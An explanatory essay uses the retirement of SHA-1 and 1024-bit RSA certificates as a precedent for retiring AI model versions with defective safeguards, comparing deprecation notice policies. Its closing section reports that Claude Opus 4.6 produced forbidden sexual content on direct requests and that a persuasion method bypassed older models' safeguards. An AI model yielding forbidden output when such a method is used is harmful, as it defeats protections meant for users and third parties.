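# The forced migration from SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA as a precedent for retiring AI models with defective safeguards

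## Certificates, model versions and what it means to retire one

Web browsers once relied on two pieces of cryptography, SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA, to check that a website was genuine. Both grew weaker as computers became faster and researchers found better attacks. Between about 2011 and 2017, browser makers and the organisations that issue website certificates withdrew both from the public web, and website owners had to replace certificates that still worked.

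Companies that sell access to AI models now face a similar decision. They sell several versions of a model at once, and customers build products around particular versions. Suppose a developer learns that requests worded a certain way reliably get an older version, still used by paying customers, to give dangerous instructions it should refuse to give. A newer version is less vulnerable. The developer has to decide whether and when to retire the older version, and who should pay for the change. Customers who switch have to retest their products and may have to rework them. But as long as the older version stays in use, anyone who can send it a request can exploit the fault, and the people harmed may have no dealings with the developer or its customers.

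### How a browser checks a website

A website identifies itself to browsers with a certificate, a signed file that links the site to its public key. The site's owner keeps the matching private key secret. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

The signature on the certificate comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to sign certificates. The CA runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint rather than the whole file. SHA-1 is one such function, and it was replaced by SHA-256, which produces a longer fingerprint. A browser that receives a certificate recomputes the fingerprint, uses the CA's public key to check that the signature matches it, and checks that the certificate has not expired. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper,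 2008) points out that certificates can safely travel over untrusted connections because the browser can do all this by itself.

The browser still needs the CA's public key. Usually that key arrives in a second certificate, which another CA has signed, and there may be a third above it. Cooper explains that such chains are necessary because software starts with only a limited number of CA keys it can be sure of. These keys make up the root store, and every valid chain has to end at one of them. The root store's maintainer, typically the maker of the browser or operating system, decides which keys to include. If the maintainer removes a key, every certificate below it stops working in the maintainer's software, unless that certificate also has a chain to another key in the store.

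SHA-1 was vulnerable to collisions, in which two different files have the same fingerprint. An attacker who can create a collision prepares a harmless certificate and a dangerous one with the same fingerprint, persuades a CA to sign the harmless one, and copies the signature onto the dangerous one. The browser cannot detect that the CA never saw the dangerous certificate.

The problem with 1024-bit RSA was its keys. An RSA public key contains a very large number that is the product of two primes, and the private key stays secret only as long as nobody can factor that number into those primes. The number is 1024 binary digits long in 1024-bit RSA and 2048 in its replacement. An attacker who factors a website's key can impersonate that site, and one who factors a CA's key can sign certificates for any site.

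*I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes an attack on a browser from 1999. Netscape 4.51 shipped with a 512-bit key in its root store from E-Certify, a long-defunct Canadian CA. A desktop computer factored the key in 32 hours. McPherrin then used the recovered private key to issue a certificate for a new website, and the old browser accepted it as long as the computer's clock was set to a date before October 2003, when the root certificate expired. Netscape had removed the key in 2002, but existing copies of 4.51 still contained the old list. McPherrin knew of nobody who had factored a 1024-bit key, but *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a forgery technique that is practical at that length. AI agents at Google DeepMind have since made such attacks cheaper, according to *Google DeepMind's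 AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

The certificate system already had a remedy for a single bad certificate. If someone steals a site's private key, for instance, the CA can revoke the certificate before it expires by putting its serial number on a published list. SHA-1 and short RSA keys were a different problem, because the weakness was in a method that a great many certificates shared. Nobody had to show that any particular certificate was fraudulent before withdrawing the method.

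The weakness also mattered more in some certificates than in others. The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary body in which CAs and browser makers vote on rules for public certificates. Its *Ballot 118* (2014) required CAs to stop issuing new SHA-1 certificates to websites at the start of 2016, but let them keep using their existing SHA-1 root certificates. This exemption makes technical sense because a browser trusts a root key for being on its list and does not rely on the fingerprint on the root certificate. A 1024-bit root key is still a risk, since every certificate below it depends on that key staying secret.

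### How a customer reaches a model

Most business customers never hold a copy of the model they use. Their software sends a request to the developer's servers through a programming interface (API), and the request names the model that should answer. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds. A model version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of weights with its own identifier. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights for each identifier unchanged for as long as the identifier works; an updated model gets a new identifier.

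Some model names are aliases, which point to whichever snapshot is newest. Google Cloud has offered aliases that always lead to the latest stable version of its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the company's aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and advised customers to name an exact version in finished products so that behaviour stayed consistent. A name does not always show whether it is an alias. For example, "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer undated names move with each release.

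This affects who has to act when a version ends. Customers on an alias move to the new snapshot without changing their software, and may notice only that answers are different. The dispute over old versions is mostly about customers who have pinned one, and so stay on it until they choose to leave or it stops running.

Many customers buy access to a model through a cloud company rather than from its developer, and the two can retire the same version on different dates. Anthropic states that models with the same snapshot date are identical across all platforms. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on the company's own API on 30 November 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 8 April 2027 as the end date for the same version on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, with higher prices possible from January. A version retired on one service can therefore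 remain available on another, though only to customers who were already using it there. Contracts can also tie a cloud service's end date to the developer's terms. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Bedrock follows OpenAI's terms for GPT-6.1 Sol, including its exceptions for safety and compliance.

Deprecation is the announcement that a model version will be shut down. Retirement, or shutdown, is when the version stops responding to requests, and the notice period is the time between the two. Vendors use these terms differently. In the documentation for Foundry, Microsoft's service for reselling models, "Deprecated" means that a model still works for existing customers, but in the programming interface it means that the model has already been retired.

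The effect on customers when a model is retired also varies. Requests to a retired model fail with an error on Anthropic's API, and they also fail on Bedrock unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. Microsoft often substitutes a newer model instead. When two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved customers on its standard service to GPT-5.1. Customers can decline such upgrades, but their deployment then stops working at retirement, and those with reserved capacity must make the move themselves. Browsers could not make a similar substitution, because a browser that rejected a SHA-1 certificate could not create a better one for the website.

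### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful output. Some safeguards are in the model's weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the tendency to refuse becomes part of those numbers. Other safeguards are outside the model. The most common is a classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them.

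Faults in a safety classifier are easier to fix than faults in trained-in refusals. Under a promise like Anthropic's, a developer cannot correct the refusals within the same version, because new weights would need a new identifier. The developer can only compensate for the fault outside the model or release a successor. Anthropic lists safety classifiers, along with request routing and sampling logic, among the parts that may change while the identifier and weights stay the same, and warns that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Customers who pin a version have therefore never had a complete guarantee that its behaviour will stay fixed, and developers have some room to repair an old version without retiring it.

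That room disappears with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. Cloud companies also host these models and retire them as they do other models. Microsoft set 30 June 2025 as the end date for the Llama 2 models it hosted, and AWS plans to drop several Llama 3 and Llama 4 models on 30 March 2027. Neither date affects copies already downloaded. Whoever runs such a copy also decides whether to put a classifier around it. The nearest counterpart among certificates, by inference, is McPherrin's Netscape, which kept trusting a key that its maker had removed from the list.

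### Routine retirement and retirement for a defect

Developers routinely retire models for reasons that have little to do with faults. Anthropic says that it currently does so to ensure capacity for new releases, and it gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also acknowledges that users lose models they value, that researchers can no longer compare those models with later ones, and that retirement poses risks to safety and to the welfare of models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* attributes one batch of retirements to declining usage, and another to improving reliability and making it easier for developers to choose a model. Both companies open their lists by saying that they retire older models as "safer and more capable" ones arrive, but this general statement does not identify a fault in any particular version.

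Vendors' terms mention retirement because of a defect mainly as an exception. OpenAI promises set notice periods "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement with shortened notice if a model turns out to have compliance or security issues. Little public evidence shows anyone using these clauses for a failed safeguard. Neither OpenAI's list of model retirements as of August 2026 nor Anthropic's as of late November gives a failed safeguard as the reason for any retirement, though the companies may have had reasons they did not publish. Customers can therefore learn almost nothing from the lists about how a retirement for a defect would proceed.

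The reason for retiring a model affects how much harm a delay does. When a model retires because few people use it, an extra three months takes up some of the developer's computing capacity and harms nobody else. When the reason is a known-defective safeguard, meaning one that the developer knows, or has credibly heard, fails in a repeatable way, a longer notice period still protects customers from a sudden break, but it also prolongs everyone else's exposure to the fault. The failure must be repeatable because hardly any safeguard is perfect, and a rule that retired every version with some flaw would leave almost nothing on sale.

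The withdrawal of SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA is a useful precedent because the web faced this trade-off in public, with specific dates and people on record as opposing them. Applying it to AI is an inference, however, because the dispute over those dates was about certificates, and people seldom discuss certificates and model retirement together. If the comparison holds, a model version is more like a signing method than a single certificate, since a fault in the weights affects every customer who uses them, however careful that customer is.

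There are three competing views on what to do with such a version. Some people want the developer to announce a date after which the old version stops for everyone, because many customers will not move without one and the risk of waiting falls partly on other people. Others would let a limited group of customers who cannot move keep the old version under tighter conditions, arguing that for some users, losing a working system does more damage than the defect. A third group would fix or add safeguards around the existing weights, arguing that customers depend on the model's behaviour and that a developer can often correct the defect while preserving that behaviour.

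## How SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA were withdrawn

The people who ran the certificate system used "deprecation" to mean three different things. The first was ending issuance, where CAs stopped signing new certificates with the old method but certificates already in use kept working. The second was a warning, where the browser still opened a site but marked it as less than secure. The third was refusal, where the browser rejected certificates that website owners had already bought.

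Each act appears to have a counterpart for AI models. Ending issuance corresponds to closing a version to new customers while letting existing ones keep it. A warning would have to reach the people who use a product built on the old version, as well as the company that built the product. Refusal corresponds to retiring the version.

With both SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA, refusal came years after the first announcement. It came about two years later than planned for 1024-bit RSA and up to 18 weeks later for SHA-1.

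### 1024-bit RSA

The first deadline came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic rules for federal agencies. NIST rates cryptographic methods in bits of security, a measure of the work needed to break them, and each extra bit doubles that work. It rates 1024-bit RSA at 80 bits and 2048-bit RSA at 112. In 2005 it announced that agencies would have to reach 112 bits by the end of 2010, because research at the time suggested that attackers would by then have broken 1024-bit keys or come close.

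That forecast was too pessimistic. In *Transitions*, Barker and Roginsky (2011) postponed NIST's date by three years, to the end of 2013. They explained that nobody had reported factoring even a 768-bit RSA modulus until December 2009, that the work had taken six months on sophisticated equipment, and that factoring a 1024-bit modulus would be about a thousand times harder. They expected this to remain unrealistic for another six or seven years. They also noted that some widely used protocols still required 1024-bit keys.

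From 2011 through 2013, NIST classed signing with 1024-bit RSA keys as "deprecated", meaning it was still allowed but the user accepted some risk. After 2013, agencies could no longer create signatures with these keys. They could still check old signatures, with no end date, under a separate category called "legacy use".

NIST's rules bound only federal agencies, so the web needed its own. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and maintains its root store, set deadlines in April 2010. *Dates for Phasing out MD5-based signatures and 1024-bit moduli* (Wilson, 2010) announced that CAs must stop issuing 1024-bit certificates by the end of 2010, and that Mozilla would disable or remove every 1024-bit root key on 31 December 2013. Mozilla's wiki page of the same title warned that "Under no circumstances should any party expect continued support" for keys that short after the 2013 date. The warning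 was public by 6 October 2010, when *Formal notice given of rearrangement of deck chairs on RMS PKItanic* (Gutmann, 2010) quoted it to a cryptography mailing list.

The wiki page was less strict than that sentence suggests. By October, the "must" in the rule on issuance had become "should". A later version let CAs issue a 1024-bit certificate if the customer asked for one and gave a specific reason, such as devices that could not handle longer keys. Another caveat, which ended up shaping the whole timetable, covered long-lived certificates that CAs had sold before the policy existed. Mozilla might let these expire before it removed the root key above them, as long as nobody had found evidence of a breach.

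The CA/Browser Forum's first common rules, the Baseline Requirements, took effect in July 2012. They let CAs issue 1024-bit certificates only if they expired by the end of 2013. In June 2013 Rick Andrews of Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, noted that some CAs had started following the rules late, and asked whether those CAs had to revoke any 1024-bit certificates that would expire after the deadline. Tom Albertson of Microsoft had already told Andrews that Microsoft did not expect CAs to revoke them unless an attack was imminent.

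Wilson (2013), in *To revoke or not to revoke 1024*, gave a similar answer for Mozilla, writing that the exact date did not matter "as long as the transition is completed before it becomes an emergency". Wilson added that Mozilla's notice should have said "after" 31 December, and gave the first quarter of 2014 as the new goal. Six months before the deadline, two major browser makers had therefore let CAs know that nothing would stop working on that date.

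The main obstacle was certificates that CAs had already sold. According to Mozilla's public bug report *Remove or turn off trust bits for Symantec 1024-bit root certs*, CAs were still selling five-year certificates in October 2010, when Mozilla formally told them about the change, so many were valid until 2015. Symantec was contacting the owners, but it had sold many of the certificates through resellers.

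Mozilla therefore removed the keys in phases. In September 2014, Firefox 32 stopped trusting eight 1024-bit root keys for websites, which belonged to Entrust, SECOM, GoDaddy, RSA, Symantec and NetLock, as described in Mozilla's *Phasing out Certificates with 1024-bit RSA Keys*. Visitors to a site that depended on one of these keys saw an "Untrusted Connection" error. The error could also appear on a site with a 2048-bit key if its server still sent browsers a 1024-bit intermediate certificate, which links the site's certificate to the root. The site's owner then had to download a replacement intermediate certificate from the CA.

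Firefox 36 dropped five more keys, which belonged to Verizon and Symantec, according to Mozilla's *Phase 2*. Computerworld's *The end for 1024-bit SSL certificates is near* (2015) gave Firefox 36's release date as 24 February 2015. Mozilla planned to remove the last two keys, which carried the Equifax name but belonged to Symantec, in the first half of that year.

This last phase went wrong. Mozilla switched off both Equifax keys in the test versions of Firefox 38, and usage reports from the earliest versions looked normal. But in April 2015 reports from the later beta version showed "considerable breakage", according to Mozilla's *Temporarily re-enable Equifax Secure Certificate Authority 1024-bit root*. The engineers considered adding other intermediate certificates to Firefox to give the affected sites a chain to a stronger key. This could not work for most of the sites, because the Equifax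 key had signed their certificates directly and only that key could verify the signatures.

Shortly before the release, Mozilla restored trust in one of the two keys. It left the other distrusted because only a dozen certificates valid beyond 2014 depended on it. Symantec's figures showed that the restored key had signed its last certificate on 23 August 2011, almost eight months after Mozilla had wanted CAs to stop.

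Mozilla's *Turn off Trust bits for Equifax Secure Certificate Authority 1024-bit root certificate* set out a new plan to remove the key in Firefox 44. Waiting would let most of the certificates below it expire during 2015, give Mozilla time to collect more detailed usage data before trying again, and avoid breaking websites during the November and December shopping season. Mozilla reserved the right to act earlier if a threat appeared. Firefox 44, released in January 2016, no longer accepted the key for websites, but Firefox's root store still trusted it for email until Mozilla removed it altogether that September.

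Mozilla removed its first 1024-bit root certificates eight months after the deadline of 31 December 2013, and its last almost 25 months after it. NIST had already postponed its own deadline by three years. Barker and Roginsky's estimate implied that someone might factor a 1024-bit key between about 2016 and 2018, so the delay used up most of the safety margin in the 2013 deadline. There is no known attack on a 1024-bit root key that resulted from the delay, but Mozilla could not have known this when it postponed the removal.

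### SHA-1

In March 2006, a year after researchers published a faster way to find SHA-1 collisions, NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical and said they must use its successors after 2010. Barker and Roginsky later allowed SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013, though they described signing certificates with it as very high risk. In 2011, the CA/Browser Forum recommended that CAs move away from SHA-1 as soon as possible, but set no date.

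On 12 November 2013, Microsoft barred the CAs in its root store from issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites or software after 1 January 2016 (Microsoft, 2013). It also said it would stop recognising SHA-1 certificates after 2016 (*Security Advisory 2880823*, 2013). Microsoft left this gap deliberately, explaining in the comments on its *SHA1 Deprecation Policy* that websites would take longer to change than software publishers.

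One reader objected there that few CAs could switch so quickly. Certificates could last up to 39 months, the reader said, so CAs would have to stop selling three-year SHA-1 certificates almost at once if those certificates were to stop working at the start of 2017.

Google responded to the same problem with warnings. In September 2014 it explained that it wanted websites to stop using SHA-1 before anyone demonstrated an attack (Google, 2014). Its experience with an older hash function, MD5, had shown that this would be hard. When Chrome stopped accepting MD5, some businesses and schools found that their network software still depended on it and had to hurry to get updates. For SHA-1, Chrome would show increasingly serious warnings over three versions, depending on when a site's certificate expired.

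| Certificate expires | Chrome 39 (November 2014) | Chrome 40 (after the holidays) | Chrome 41 (early 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2016 | No warning | No warning | Lock with yellow triangle |
| June to December 2016 | No warning | Lock with yellow triangle | Lock with yellow triangle |
| 2017 or later | Lock with yellow triangle | Blank page icon, as for an unencrypted site | Lock with red X, address struck through in red |

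None of these symbols stopped a visitor from opening the site. A site owner could also avoid them and keep using SHA-1 by choosing a certificate that expired before 2016. Google's own sites used SHA-1 certificates that lasted about three months, which commenters found hypocritical. But this was consistent with the plan's purpose, because the warnings were worst for certificates that would still be valid after the cutoff, and such certificates had delayed the removal of 1024-bit RSA.

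Other commenters had more practical complaints. People who managed many sites had bought three-year certificates only months earlier, and now had to replace them or let visitors see a warning. One estimated that the work would take an hour or more for each of over 40 servers. Another argued that warnings about certificates that were still safe would teach people to ignore warnings.

That month, Mozilla agreed that CAs should not issue SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016 and that browsers should not trust them after 1 January 2017. Its first warnings were milder than Chrome's and appeared in the Web Console, a developer panel that ordinary visitors rarely see.

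The CA/Browser Forum then adopted the date Microsoft had already imposed for ending issuance as a common rule, through Ballot 118, which Kelvin Yiu of Microsoft proposed. When voting closed on 16 October 2014, all four participating browser makers and 23 CAs had voted in favour, and only SECOM Trust Systems had voted against.

From 2016, the Forum banned new SHA-1 certificates for intermediate CAs as well as for websites. It also advised CAs to stop issuing, from 16 January 2015, any SHA-1 certificate that would expire after 1 January 2017. CAs could keep using SHA-1 until 2017 to sign their replies to browsers checking whether a certificate was still valid. The ballot did not require browsers to reject SHA-1 certificates, and each browser maker continued to set its own date for doing so.

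Issuance mostly stopped on time, although Facebook, Cloudflare and some payment companies sought exceptions. Browser makers enforced the rule by rejecting certificates that broke it. Google's *An update on SHA-1 certificates in Chrome* (2015) announced that Chrome 48 would show an error for any SHA-1 certificate that a public CA issued in 2016 or later. Wilson's *Update to phasing out SHA-1 Certs* (2015) described the same plan for Firefox 43, though users could click past the error.

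Mozilla ran into trouble banning SHA-1 certificates in January 2016. Some organisations use network appliances that intercept their users' encrypted traffic and replace each website's certificate with a new one. If the appliance signed the replacements with SHA-1, the ban could affect every secure site a user tried to visit. Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* cites this episode as the reason for moving more carefully the next time.

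The last step for public websites was for browsers to refuse all SHA-1 certificates. In late 2015, after new research on collisions, Google considered moving its deadline from January 2017 to July 2016, and Mozilla also reconsidered its timing. Instead, the three main browser makers all finished slightly late.

Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public CAs in version 56. Google's *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome* (2016) scheduled that version for around the end of January 2017, about four weeks after the original cutoff date. In 2015 Google had planned to block private certificates, which organisations issue for their own internal networks, at the same time as public ones. It later postponed the block on private certificates to Chrome 57 in March, and administrators could change a setting to keep them working until the first version after 1 January 2019.

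Mozilla took about eight weeks to introduce Firefox's ban on SHA-1 certificates. In December 2016 it tested for the problem it had met that January by having copies of Firefox connect to a Mozilla server and report which certificate they received. More than 2.8 million copies received the right one, and none accepted an intercepting certificate that depended on a publicly trusted key. Mozilla then turned on the ban for a growing share of users, beginning with Firefox 51 in January 2017.

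Researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google revealed the first practical SHA-1 collision on 23 February 2017. The same day, Mozilla announced in *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* that its ban on SHA-1 would reach all Firefox users on 24 February. The ban was on by default in Firefox 52. Because the withdrawal was nearly complete, Mozilla did not have to make an emergency change.

Microsoft was the first to announce a date but the last of the three to enforce one. By November 2016 it had moved its date from 1 January to 14 February 2017, according to InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates*. That month it also reversed an earlier enforcement step to align with the rest of the industry. It blocked SHA-1 websites in Edge and Internet Explorer 11 on 9 May 2017, 18 weeks after the original date (Microsoft, 2017).

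### What remained after 2017

These blocks covered websites with certificates from public CAs, and many other uses of SHA-1 continued. Microsoft's *Windows Enforcement of SHA1 Certificates* lists signatures on software and email among the uses that the May 2017 change did not affect. Older versions of Internet Explorer and other companies' Windows programs that relied on Microsoft's cryptographic software also kept accepting SHA-1 websites. Microsoft said it would eventually distrust SHA-1 everywhere in Windows, but it gave no date and said the timing would depend on research on attacks.

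Some SHA-1 signatures also survived inside the public certificate system. Ballot 118 had stopped CAs from creating new SHA-1 intermediate certificates but had not made them revoke existing ones, some of which were valid for a very long time. CAs were still using SHA-1 to sign some of their lists of revoked certificates. The CA/Browser Forum restricted one related use in 2022, and its *Ballot SC097* (2026) dealt with the rest by giving CAs until 15 September 2026 to revoke every unexpired SHA-1 intermediate certificate and stop using SHA-1 in new revocation lists.

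The vote closed on 23 January 2026, with 26 CAs and four browser makers in favour and nobody against. SECOM, the only opponent in 2014, voted yes. The change was probably much easier to accept by then, because the main browsers had refused SHA-1 intermediates for public websites since 2017. The proposers from Google listed promoting "cyber hygiene" among its benefits. A similar rule for email certificates followed in May.

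SHA-1 is still being phased out outside certificates. NIST had long allowed agencies to use it where collisions do not matter, for example in codes that let two parties with a shared secret check that nobody has altered a message. In December 2022 NIST urged agencies to give up these uses too, as soon as possible. It plans to end all use of SHA-1 for protecting new data by 31 December 2030, more than 24 years after it first told agencies to stop signing with it. Even then, agencies may still need SHA-1 to handle data they protected earlier.

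### The two timetables compared

The table starts from the first notice that gave CAs a date. Each root store's maintainer decides separately, so for RSA the table gives Firefox's dates for refusal and the last exception. For SHA-1, it gives Microsoft's refusal date, the latest of the three browser makers'.

| Step | 1024-bit RSA | Years since previous step | SHA-1 | Years since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
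| First warning with a date | April 2010 | – | November 2013 | – |
| End of issuance | End of 2013 | 3.7 | January 2016 | 2.1 |
| End of acceptance for websites | January 2016 | 2.1 | May 2017 | 1.4 |
| Last exception in the public certificate system | September 2016 (email use of the last Equifax key) | 0.7 | September 2026 (old intermediates and revocation lists) | 9.4 |

1024-bit RSA took almost six years to go from the first dated warning to refusal, and SHA-1 took three and a half. Each took ten or eleven years counting from NIST's first notices to federal agencies, in 2005 and 2006.

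Certificate lifetimes probably explain much of why the SHA-1 dates slipped less than the 1024-bit RSA dates. Microsoft gave almost 38 months' notice for SHA-1 when new certificates lasted at most 39 months, so nearly all of them could expire before browsers refused them. Chrome's warnings also discouraged owners from buying certificates that would last past that point. Mozilla formally notified CAs about 1024-bit RSA 38 months before its deadline, but CAs had until recently been selling 60-month certificates. Those certificates ran out towards the end of 2015, and Firefox dropped the last 1024-bit key a few weeks later.

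Other differences may also have helped. Removing a root key cuts off every dependent certificate at once, and by 2016 a SHA-1 collision looked much closer than factoring a 1024-bit key.

If certificate lifetimes were the main reason, AI developers will find the SHA-1 timetable harder to copy. A certificate is issued with an expiry date, so the number in use falls even if the owners do nothing. But a customer who pins a model version can keep using it until the developer shuts it down.

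## The case for a fixed cutoff date

The simplest argument for a fixed date is that nothing else is certain to move customers who have pinned an old model version. Browser makers made this argument about certificates, and applying it to AI models is an inference. AI developers set end dates for their models, but mostly for commercial reasons. Their policies also tend to set the earliest date on which a version may be retired, whereas browser makers tried to set the latest date on which old certificates could be used.

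### The browser makers' arguments

Even Wilson, who was willing to let Mozilla's 1024-bit deadline slip, wanted the work finished before an emergency. If browser makers wait for an attack, they have to choose between breaking thousands of websites without warning and leaving visitors exposed.

Wilson wanted different dates for different uses. Websites and signed software were to change soon, but email certificates could run until they expired, even if that took a couple of years. By the same reasoning, a developer could withdraw an old model version first from the products where its fault does the most harm.

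Mozilla's policy also required that if a CA issued a 1024-bit certificate as an exception for old equipment, the CA, the certificate's owner and the "relying parties" each had to decide whether to accept the risk and any liability. Relying parties are the people who depend on a certificate to know which site they are visiting. In practice few of them could have made that decision, because few would have known how long a site's key was.

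The argument intensified in December 2015, when the CA/Browser Forum discussed a proposal for "LV" certificates, which would have let CAs keep issuing SHA-1 certificates to websites that wanted to reach people with old browsers. Cloudflare had said 1.69% of users had browsers that could not handle SHA-2, the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256. Facebook put the figure at up to 7%.

Sigbjørn Vik, who worked for the browser maker Opera, argued in *Concerns with the proposal for LV certificates* (2015) that both companies should instead have counted the devices that could not run any free browser supporting SHA-2. As websites stopped working in old browsers during 2016, Vik wrote, people would have to switch to more secure ones, and "this is a good thing". Firefox, Chrome and Opera all offered free browsers that supported SHA-2 on very old versions of Windows XP, and Opera Mini ran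 on the vast majority of phones.

Vik gave no figure for those devices, and Opera stood to gain users from the change. Some people whose devices could run a newer browser may not have known how to install one. But the distinction is useful because a count of people who still use something old includes everyone who has had no reason to change, and a cutoff gives them a reason to.

Ryan Sleevi of Google raised a broader objection in the message that Vik was answering. Supporters of LV certificates assumed that modern browsers would reject SHA-1 anyway, so only people with old browsers would be at risk. Sleevi replied that browser makers would be able to reject SHA-1 in 2017 only because CAs had to stop issuing it in 2016, a rule that had shown website owners that SHA-1 had no future. The proposal relied on the benefits of a "hard deprecation", with a firm end, even though it offered only a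 soft one.

Without a firm end date, Sleevi wrote, "you suffer the first mover problem". The first browser to reject a method looks broken to its users, who can switch to a rival that still opens their favourite sites. The first website to change loses visitors with old software, while its competitors keep theirs. Even if they would all prefer that everyone change, each may wait for someone else to start. A common date removes most of the penalty for moving, because everyone moves at about the same time. Sleevi expected the same problem when the web has to replace RSA altogether with methods that resist quantum computers.

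The exception would also have exposed people who had no part in it. Another participant in the discussion noted that an attacker who found a SHA-1 collision could forge a certificate for any website, even one that had never asked for an LV certificate. Sleevi added that an attacker would probably go further and forge a CA certificate, which could then sign certificates for any number of sites.

The first mover problem only partly carries over to AI. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retire a flawed version without waiting for its rivals, but it may lose customers to a rival that keeps flawed versions running. Customers face a similar problem, since a company that switches early pays to retest its product while its competitors save the money. A single cutoff date for all customers of a version solves the problem between customers but not the one between developers.

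### How much notice AI developers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, such as those for coding or deep research. Preview models may get much less, "such as 2 weeks". If it retires a model for safety or compliance reasons, the company promises only as much notice as it can reasonably give. Some customers may also be able to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date.

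Anthropic's deprecation page makes no such exception to its 60-day minimum notice period. In 2025, the company announced the retirement of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months ahead, but every retirement it has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice.

Google has no comparable standard period. Under its terms as of May 2026, Google Cloud would announce a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version was out and block new access one month before that date.

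Google has often retired models much faster on its separate Gemini API. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and announced that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon, introduced in October as Google's most capable model for complex coding and science, will last nine weeks. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements, Google gave two weeks' notice that requests for Argon would go to a newer model from 15 December.

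| Model | Announcement | End of service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 version) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 183 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
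| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 (planned) | 14 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None |

The shortest periods are easier for customers than they seem. Argon and its replacement accept requests in the same format, so existing software should keep working. The move from Gemini 2.5 was harder because the newer models reject some settings that the old ones accepted.

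Still, these figures support a firm date. None of the retirements in the table had a stated safety reason. When Google closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users in September 2026, it said it wanted to maintain enough capacity. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its retirements. If customers can manage with 29 or 60 days when a company needs its computers for something else, it is hard to argue that they need longer when the old version is putting other people at risk.

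It is unclear from the companies' published lists whether any developer has used a safety clause to end a hosted version early. As of August 2026, the shortest notice OpenAI had given for any model retirement announced since the start of 2025 was 87 days, for a small coding model.

The larger gap is that none of the three companies' notice policies sets a latest date by which a version with a known fault must be retired. The policies protect customers from a version ending too soon. Anthropic, for example, gives each active model a tentative "not sooner than" retirement date. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on 15 October 2026, and in early December it was still active, with no end date. Mozilla, by contrast, warned that nobody should expect support for short keys after 2013, and it did so to protect website visitors.

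### Claude Opus 4.6

A case from August 2026 shows what can happen without such a date. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote sexually explicit material, which the company's rules forbid, in response to all 10 direct requests. Two accounts of that report, Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) and 凤凰网's *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026), say that the safeguards of two other old models, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, failed against a persuasion method developed by an independent researcher in Britain. Newer models, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, resisted it.

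The fault appears to meet both parts of the definition of a known-defective safeguard. First, it was repeatable. Besides the 10 direct requests, the persuasion method worked in five separate tests, according to Begeek. TechCrunch asked an independent AI safety researcher to review its testing, and the researcher found the approach reasonable. Second, Anthropic had been in a position to know about the fault. The British researcher had reported it through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find faults, and by email to its user safety team, but had received only automatic replies.

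The test was small, with ten requests for one kind of content. The comparison with newer models covers only the persuasion method, and neither account gives the newer models' results on the direct requests that Opus 4.6 failed every time.

Opus 4.6 was still popular. On one day in August it handled about 1.17 million requests through OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. Haiku 4.5 reached 5 million on its busiest day that month. Both were also available through Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, so total use was higher. By Vik's reasoning, these figures reflect use by people who had not moved, but do not measure how many were unable to move.

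According to 凤凰网, Anthropic replied that it strengthens its safeguards with each release, and that users across the industry can steer role-play towards inappropriate answers. It cited its own 2025 research, which found that sexual or romantic role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude. It also said that a weakness on adult content did not imply an equal weakness in high-risk areas such as cyberattacks, which have separate protections.

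The answer also depended on severity. In July 2026 Anthropic had described a scale for forbidden content, from benign to harmful, and said it might mainly increase its monitoring for the milder cases. 凤凰网 concluded that adult role-play would naturally rank low on this scale, and considered the reasoning fair but limited.

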